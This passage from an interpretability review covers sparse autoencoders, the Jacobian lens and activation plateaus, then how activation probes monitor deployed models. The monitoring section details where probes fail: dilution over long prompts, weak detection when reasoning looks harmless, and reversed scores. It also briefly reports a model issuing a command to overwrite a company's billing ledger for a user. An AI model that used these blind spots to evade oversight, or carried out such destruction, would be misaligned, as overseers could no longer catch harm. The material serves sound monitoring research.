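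The proposed remedy starts all the feature directions inside the subspace where the activations vary most, here the top 768 of 4,096 principal directions. In an SAE with 32,768 features, this reduced the average number of dead features from about 16,000 to four. Starting them in a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the choice of subspace matters. With a million features, the new starting point alone still left many dead. Reducing the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% also required SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the parameters with a nonzero gradient.

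Low rank is probably not the only cause of dead features. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but with 32 active features, 46% of the dictionary was dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23. The study does not identify the mechanism. Reviving the features reduced the reconstruction error by only about 5%, and the new starting point helped little on the residual stream. A researcher who knows the active subspace can search for features with less compute, but still has to work out what they mean.

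### A few directions at a time

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer of several Claude models, they calculated how a small change to one token's activation affects the final activations at that position and later ones. They averaged the resulting matrices, called Jacobians, over positions and a thousand texts, then multiplied the average by the unembedding, the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, a small change in the "spider" direction increases the model's tendency to say "spider" now or later more than an equal change in any other direction.

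The method can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

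Only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The structure is sparse because so few directions are active at once, but it isn't low-rank, because in the middle layers the whole set of directions spans most of the residual stream. If every activation combined 25 of 4,096 perpendicular directions, and all the directions were equally common, each activation would take only 25 numbers to describe, plus a list of which directions they belong to. Yet the activations as a whole would have nearly equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, so a participation ratio can't detect the sparsity.

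Removing the ten strongest of these directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments barely changed. The directions seem to matter for some kinds of computation and not others. They also cover only concepts with a single-token name.

*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an outside test in which the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers when its readings were reduced to the largest values. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all the prompts, all of them generic filler, and they reflected a few coordinates with extremely large values. GPT-2 is much smaller than the Claude models and has an unusually lopsided spectrum, so the failure may be due more to GPT-2 than to the method. Still, it shows that a good score for such a lens can't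 be trusted without checking the words it returns.

### What the small components carry

Low-rank descriptions can lead researchers to keep only the large components. Quemy found that doing so in GPT-2 small would discard most of what affects the output. There is similar evidence from the vocabulary and the weights.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, studied 27 simple concepts, such as male and female or a country and its capital. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations of paired words, then compared the resulting vector with the principal directions of the tokens' unembedding vectors, ordered from highest variance to lowest. To capture half of a random vector's squared length takes the top directions that together hold 76% of the total variance. For the concept vectors, it took 93% on average over 17 models,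 so they lay more in the low-variance directions. SAE features and linear probes also tended toward low-variance directions in the models where the researchers could test them. Two small Llama models showed no gap between concept vectors and random vectors, and one other model showed the reverse.

These are variances across the vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that the principal directions of ordinary activations would miss the same concepts. Acharya and colleagues also found that the difference between two words' unembedding vectors lies mainly along high-variance directions. They suggest that the model moves meaning into lower-variance directions as it processes text, but they have not tracked this across layers.

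They tested the idea by steering, which means adding a vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + α·v

The researchers split each concept vector and added either the part along the tenth of directions with the highest variance or the part along the tenth with the lowest, using a number α to set the strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 383%, compared with 223% for the low-variance part. Two other models showed a similar difference, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral 7B did not. The researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results for the full range.

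Some of this difference is expected, because pushing the activation along a direction in which the unembedding vectors barely vary has little direct effect on the token scores. The difference is an advantage for steering only if the push still changes the concept. Grammar and meaning are also far from cleanly divided between the high-variance and low-variance directions. In six of eight models, the high-variance directions were better for identifying a word's part of speech, but only by about 2 to 5 percentage points, and neither set did nearly as well as the full activation.

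In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each weight matrix, set one tenth of them to zero and measured the damage. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm. But in the MLP matrices of a small Pythia model, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a tenth from the middle.

A small singular value can matter if the input varies a lot along its singular vector, as in the earlier network with two directions. Staats and colleagues found that the singular vectors for the smallest values often line up with principal directions of the activations, but this doesn't establish that the activations vary a lot in those directions.

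They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning did not clearly change the final accuracy, while removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They warn that compressing a model this way could undo its alignment training. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only reading comprehension.

### An exact linear map for one text

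Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, looks for content in the largest components of a different matrix. Almost every operation in many current transformers has the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. If one calculates A for a particular text and then holds it fixed, the whole model becomes linear for that text:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

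Here x_i is the embedding of token i, J_i is a matrix and y is the final activation from which the model predicts the next token. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this sum matched the real activation with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

Golden's matrices describe how the model computed its output for one input, and they reproduce that output exactly, but predicting how the output would change with the input requires an ordinary Jacobian. A single Swish unit, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x), shows the difference. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives a linear map with slope 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly. If x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, but the fixed map predicts a rise of only 0.088. The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is 1.091, which predicts the change correctly, but multiplying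 it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of the actual output, 1.762.

The tiny error follows from the algebra, so it mostly confirms that the software works. Other matrices can also reproduce the output exactly. For one token, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y, and it always has rank one. So any evidence that Golden's map reveals the model's computation has to come from the directions it contains.

Golden translated the leading directions into the tokens they most resemble. When Qwen 3 14B read "The bridge out of Marin is the" and predicted "only", the leading directions from about layer 25 onwards matched words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only". The leading directions in early layers were unintelligible. In 100 short phrases, one direction dominated the matrices for most tokens, but it often represented grammar. For the phrase "To see", the strongest direction in both Llama and Qwen matched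 words such as "the", "a" and "what". More distinctive associations tended to appear in the weaker directions, so even here the largest component was not the most informative about a text's subject.

The map can also steer a model. Golden calculated it for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the activations for other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. In a text about a visit to Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon and wrote that it might be the name of a hiking trail. These are pilot results with one phrase and three models.

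### Plateaus and boundaries

Steering requires large changes to activations, and a Jacobian may not predict their effects. To test this, researchers can take two prompts that differ only in their last token, blend the two early activations at that position in different proportions, and run the rest of the model on each blend. If the response were linear, the output would move steadily from one result to the other. It does for some pairs of prompts, but for others it hardly moves at first, then changes abruptly, then stays almost constant again. The stretches where the output barely changes are called activation plateaus.

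In GPT-2 Large, each layer makes the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the attention outputs constant across the blends has little effect, but holding the MLP outputs constant removes the plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians are also largest near the boundary.

Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in Claude when they blended the embeddings of two country names in ordinary sentences, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The Jacobian lens also starts to return meaningful words at roughly this depth.

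A simple calculation shows how plateaus can build up. Let p be the position between result A (p = 0) and result B (p = 1), and suppose each layer replaces p with 3p² − 2p³.

| Starting position | After one layer | After five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.00006 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.99994 |

Starting from A, a push of 0.3 has practically no effect, while a push of 0.6 moves the result almost all the way to B. A steering vector could therefore seem useless at a low strength and dominate the output at twice that strength. A single test at low strength is not enough to reject a steering vector, and a small side effect may not stay small as the strength increases.

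This is compatible with the nearly linear behaviour reported in other studies. In the example, no single layer moves p by more than 0.1, so a straight line fits each layer well, just as Kayal and Dashti's matrix fitted the steps between layers of real models. But each layer's slight curve compounds over the five layers. Jaca and colleagues measured a proportional response to tiny disturbances in the middle layers. Any smooth function is almost linear over a small enough distance, both on a plateau and at a boundary, though the slopes differ. Golden's map is linear by construction and holds for only one text.

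The example may also help explain why an averaged Jacobian predicts large swaps well. The slope is zero at both ends of the path from A to B, so a Jacobian measured at either end would predict no effect. The average slope along the path is 1, which gives the correct total change. The comparison is loose because the Jacobian lens averages over texts instead of along a path, but some of those texts probably lie in more sensitive regions.

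### Does sensitivity reveal content?

A Lyapunov exponent by itself does not describe content, which is a common objection to dynamical descriptions. Rotating a model's activation space, or swapping the directions for France and China throughout the network, would leave the exponent unchanged. Plateaus make the exponent even less informative because they make it depend on the starting point. In the example, a small disturbance at the boundary grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer (an exponent of 0.41), while one at the centre of a plateau vanishes.

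Counts of dimensions have the same weakness, however. Two models with an effective rank of 42 can represent entirely different things. A fair comparison would use the directions each approach finds, since a principal direction and a singular vector of a Jacobian can both have a meaning.

Sensitivity has the advantage of showing where an intervention is likely to work. In Claude's middle layers, an MLP amplified the Jacobian lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of individual units in the previous MLP about as much as random ones.

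Pushing the activations can change the output a great deal just by ruining the model's grammar, so a researcher still needs to check what changed. The concept also has to be active in the model for the intervention to work well. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in sentences about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked best if the original concept's direction was already strongly active. Swaps were most reliable for countries and worked poorly for number words.

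Average sensitivity also can't show whether a particular task depends on a direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had another representation of the language that the swap did not change.

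### Two predictions about one intervention

Suppose a researcher adds a vector to a middle-layer activation to make the model represent China instead of France. The two descriptions have different implications for this edit.

| Question | Low-rank structure | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the vector should matter most? | The part that holds most of the variance | The part that later layers respond to |
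| What happens at twice the strength? | No prediction | About twice the effect for a tiny push, possibly a sudden switch for a large one |
| What will the model write? | Unknown until someone decodes the directions | Unknown until someone decodes the directions |

The first entry for low-rank structure also assumes that whatever varies most matters most. In an experiment that bears on this assumption, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They built a vector for each concept from the model's activations, without using the Jacobian lens, then split it into a part made of Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They rescaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to swap the chosen item for another. The lens part brought the new item into the model's top five answers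 in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%.

This favours sensitivity, but less than it appears to, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test because the word the researchers swap is not the answer. On these questions, the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials and the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped it from reactivating the lens directions in later layers.

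The prediction about strength is harder to judge. In the swaps between countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength raised successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. A steady response could produce this increase, but so could sharp boundaries if the threshold differs between trials. To distinguish the two, one could raise the strength in small steps within each trial and measure the Jacobian at every step. If plateaus determine the result, the answer should change at the strength where the Jacobian is largest.

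## Which description is more useful for monitoring a model in use?

Monitoring means checking a running model for behavior its operators want to know about, such as helping someone break into a computer or inventing a fact. A monitor can read the model's text or its activations. The model has already computed the activations, so checking them can take far less compute than having a second language model read every exchange.

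A good monitor catches most harmful responses, rarely raises a false alarm, and keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. It also has to use little enough compute to run all the time. When it raises an alarm, a reviewer needs a reason they can check, such as the passage that triggered it.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million responses would include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Catching every harmful response would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless responses.

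Checking every alarm with a second monitor helps a lot. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. The second monitor runs on only 1% of the traffic, so it can use much more compute per response. In practice, both monitors will often misclassify the same responses, which makes the gain smaller.

Many studies report only the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad response scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can mislead when harm is rare. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the bad responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an AUROC of 0.81, it catches about 14%.

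### A direction that a probe can read

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is an activation, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The probe measures how far the activation lies along the direction w and converts this into a probability.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) cites probes trained to detect mathematical errors, hallucinations and, in work by Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), strategic deception. Deception is hard to label because the same false sentence can be a lie or a mistake. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for deception detectors with specific targets instead of one general detector.

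A working linear probe shows that a property is readable along one direction, but not that the activations as a whole are low-rank. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and those for harmful responses are shifted by 4 along one of them. A probe with its threshold halfway along the shift catches about 98% of harmful responses and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones. Even if half of all responses are harmful, the participation ratio is still about 4,080 out of a possible 4,096.

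Keeping only the leading principal directions before training a probe saves computation, but it could remove the signal if the concept lies in a low-variance direction. Many of the concepts in the study by Acharya and colleagues lay in such directions.

### Long texts and diluted scores

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of nearly a million tokens made up mostly of code.

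| Monitor | False alarms, short harmless prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
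| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Dilution can explain why the averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.001. Taking the highest moving average avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger an alarm. If each token position has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance of at least one.

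The attention probe in the third row passes each activation through a small MLP, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. It did much better on long prompts, even though it was not trained on any. Kramár and colleagues also got good results by training directly on long prompts, but this raised the training cost 22-fold.

The attention probe had a combined error score of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The score penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

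### A probe that reads every token

A newer probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, finds where harm occurs in a long session better than the language models it was compared with. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built it for Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, scores every token as the model processes it, and keeps a small running memory of what came before.

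They trained the probe on about a million passages from sessions in which the model used tools. A language model labelled each passage by answering a series of questions about it. They then set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, which they had chosen to be difficult.

On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with its threshold set in the same way. The comparison favours the probe, which specialises in cyber misuse and was trained on the same kind of labels that the test used. The probe's advantage disappeared on single requests outside a long session. It caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

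Ordinary work is a better guide to false alarms in use. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the same threshold and 0.09% at a stricter one. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were harmful, the stricter threshold would still give about 900 false alarms and at most 100 true ones per million sessions. A second check could handle that many, but there are too many false alarms to block users automatically.

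The probe does a tiny fraction of the model's arithmetic, but it slows serving disproportionately because the software has to wait for each score before releasing a token. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the model's own GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

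Scoring individual tokens also shows reviewers which passages to check. In one test session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as a routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request to overwrite the ledger with random bytes, the model's reasoning, and the command it then issued. Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained on labels for individual passages located harm better than those trained on one label per session, but the session-trained probes were better at telling whether a session contained any harm.

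The Iris Cyber Probe isn't linear, but it still reads relatively few directions. Reading each direction takes as many parameters as the model's width, so a probe with 350,000 parameters could read at most 50 directions in a model of width 7,000. A monitor can therefore work well using only a small part of the activation space, even if the activations fill most of it.

### Does training for stability help?

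Researchers have mainly used dynamics to detect factual errors rather than misuse. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li et al., 2026) is the most explicit attempt. It proposes that correct answers come from stable regions, where a small perturbation leaves the answer unchanged, and that hallucinations arise at the unstable edges of what a model knows.

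Their probe V(h, δ) estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It reads activations h from three layers and a number δ that gives the size of a disturbance. During training, they disturb the text or the activations by increasing amounts and add a penalty whenever the estimate rises with δ:

penalty = average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

The new probe had higher average precision than a plain probe in 15 of 16 tests, which covered four language models on four question sets each. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, but the median was only 0.7.

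The new probe also has a different architecture and reads several layers, so stability training isn't the only difference. Removing just the penalty lowered the score on TriviaQA by 3 to 5 points, which is better evidence that the penalty helps. But removing the disturbed training examples slightly improved results for two of the four models.

The probe probably does not measure stability. Because the disturbance δ is one of its inputs, it can satisfy the penalty by lowering its estimate whenever δ is large, regardless of what happens inside the language model. The estimate for an ordinary response is V(h, 0), which involves no disturbance. Luan and colleagues show that the trained probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, but they trained it to do this. The penalty may simply prevent overfitting.

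The probe was also less accurate on new datasets. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 5 to 21 points lower on two other datasets than probes trained on those datasets. Luan and colleagues don't report the same test for a plain probe.

### Updates from layer to layer

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) instead uses how activations change from layer to layer. At each layer, it compares how attention is distributed over the tokens with how strongly the layer's update points along each token's activation. If the two match, attention probably drove the update, and if they differ, the MLP probably contributed more. This comparison gives one number per layer, and a small network uses these few dozen numbers to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

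Across three models and four datasets, this method had a higher AUROC than a plain probe called SAPLMA in 10 of 12 cases. SAPLMA had the higher AUROC in the other two, both on TriviaQA. Averaged over all 12 cases, the new method's AUROC was 0.025 higher. Moving to a new dataset reduced AUROC by an average of 8.6% for the new method and 10.2% for SAPLMA. These gains are modest but useful for a monitor with about a seventh as many parameters as SAPLMA.

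The comparison doesn't isolate the value of dynamics, because the new method uses every layer and SAPLMA does not. The new method also describes how the state normally moves, not how a disturbance grows. The same is true of *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which flags likely factual errors in medical reasoning by feeding a small probe the angle and distance between a model's activations at successive layers.

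### A probe's score over time

A monitor can also use dynamics across tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran a probe at every token while seven reasoning models worked on problems, which gave a curve of scores for each response. They then trained a second classifier on features of the curves, such as trend, variability and final value.

Reading the score at a single token worked badly because the score changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. For predicting harmful answers, the last token's score gave an average AUROC of 0.72, while a probe that pooled information from all tokens by taking maximum values reached 0.925. Most of the benefit therefore came from pooling, before any analysis of the curve's shape.

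The curve helped most when the pooled probe was weak. Of the 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, 34 had a pooled-probe AUROC below 0.70. In those 34, using the curve raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. The curve gave little or no gain on a dataset where the pooled probe was already strong.

Part of this improvement may come from correcting reversed scores. On new data, one probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307, which the curve raised to 0.802. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank responses in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. Compared with the reversed scores, the curve improves AUROC by 0.109 rather than 0.495.

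The final level of the probe-score curve was most informative about harmful answers, while its variability was most informative about mathematical errors. The second result is closer to a dynamical explanation, but the variability of a probe score isn't a Lyapunov exponent. When the written reasoning looked harmless but the answer was harmful, the pooled probe and the curve each caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

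To be useful for monitoring, activations must also provide information that the output doesn't. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong error detector from output information, then added hidden states. This raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Studies that compare a probe only with a simple output measure may therefore overstate the benefit of using activations.

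### Sensitivity against effective rank

One study compares sensitivity directly with measures of dimension. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, take a model's answer, treat it as correct, and calculate how the weights of the last block would have to change to make its key name more probable. They then add random noise to the embeddings of the question and repeat the calculation. With g and g′ as the two gradients, the score is

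S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′)

A high score means a small change to the input turns the gradient in a different direction. The score had a higher AUROC than effective rank in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, by 0.06 on average. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, for example, it reached 0.81, compared with 0.72 for effective rank. It also did better than EigenScore, another measure based on the spread of internal states.

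They also tested "stubborn" hallucinations, which a model repeats confidently and barely changes when the input is disturbed. A monitor that measured only how much the output changes would miss these errors by definition. The gradient score still did better than effective rank in all six tests, by 0.01 to 0.17.

The result supports using sensitivity over a simple count of dimensions, but confidence may explain part of it. A model that gives a word a probability of 0.99 produces a much smaller gradient than one that gives it 0.6, so ‖g‖ is small for confident answers even without noise. The test for stubborn errors doesn't rule this out, because an answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all five samples about a third of the time. But measures based on output probabilities did worse than the gradient score, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

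The noise level also matters more than Liew and colleagues claim. They describe changes of less than 2%, but for Llama 2 7B on SQuAD the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80. The method needs extra forward and backward passes, and it works best when the answer contains a name the software can pick out. They warn that it may flag rare but correct facts, and their main comparisons don't include a trained probe.

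Some sensitivity measures need no additional pass. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the Jacobian of the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights p_i that add up to one. The sum of this matrix's diagonal is

1 − Σ p_i²

The sensitivity measure 1 − Σ p_i², where p_i is the attention weight on token i, is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.99 when it is spread evenly over 100. The participation ratio of the weights, a count of dimensions, is 1/Σ p_i². The sensitivity is therefore one minus the reciprocal of the participation ratio, so the edge-of-chaos and low-rank descriptions measure the same thing here.

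Other methods combine the two descriptions or use the spectrum directly. *EigenTrack* (2025) follows the eigenvalues of activations over time to flag hallucinations and unusual inputs. *D-Score* (2026) uses ratios between the singular values of a text's hidden states to check for hallucinations in a single pass.

A dimension count can also be more useful for judging a model than for judging a single response. Ma and colleagues combine the dimension of a model's reasoning paths with two other quantities into a "reasoning health" score that needs no labelled answers. The score's rank correlation with benchmark results was above 0.9. Such a score could help someone choose between models, but it doesn't identify which response to inspect.

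None of these studies compares a direct measurement of how a disturbance grows with a plain probe on the same responses. Tomihari and Karakida discuss a pseudo-energy for monitoring looped attention, but they don't make this comparison either. A fair test would give both methods the same layers, training labels and output information, and compare them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower.

### Replaying an incident

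After an alarm, someone may want to run the model again to investigate. The model's sensitivity to small changes makes this difficult, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. In half precision, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 can only be even. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because the computer rounds each 1 away, but adding the two ones first gives 2,050.

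The order can change with the number of requests the software handles at once, as it did in Jones's feedback loops. In ordinary generation, this matters when two possible next tokens are nearly tied. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) also report in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* that small initial disturbances substantially affected Qwen2-14B's reasoning.

Even rare changes make long sessions hard to reproduce. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a rerun has a 90% chance of exactly reproducing a 1,000-token response, but only a 14% chance of reproducing 20,000 tokens. These figures assume that random sampling is off or that the software repeats the same random choices.

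An investigator can avoid most of the problem by saving the text and feeding it back into the model instead of generating it again. The tokens then stay the same, and the activations should differ only by small rounding errors. Alfano and colleagues computed their training activations from recorded text this way. A probe can rescore the saved session, although a score very close to the threshold may cross it.

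Feeding a session's text back through the model shows what the model computed in that session, but not how likely it is to do the same again. Estimating that likelihood requires generating many new responses. Measuring sensitivity at each token could show where the session might easily have gone differently, and so where to start the new responses.

### How the approaches compare

Probes that read a few directions are currently the better choice for a monitor that has to run on every response. Evidence from large deployed systems supports them, and they can be used to identify a specific kind of harm. Their success supports the claim that important properties can be read from a few directions, but it is only weak evidence for the broader claim that activations are low-rank. Measures of change and sensitivity are more promising as additional signals, especially for detecting confident factual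 errors and for cases where an existing probe is weak.

| Need | Probes that read a few directions | Monitors based on dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | The probe by Alfano and colleagues flagged 0.09–0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | Most studies report only overall scores, not results at very low false-alarm rates |
| New inputs | Results vary widely. A simple probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, while a better design missed 3% | The method by Zhang and colleagues lost slightly less accuracy than a plain probe on new datasets |
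| Low cost | One probe reduced output by 0.6–4.8% | Cheap if the features come from the normal pass, but more expensive if the method has to push the input or compute gradients |
| A reason to check | A named kind of harm and, with token scores, the passage that triggered the alarm | A sign that something is unstable or unusual, usually without its content |
| Investigation after an alarm | Can score the saved text again | Could show where a rerun is likely to diverge |
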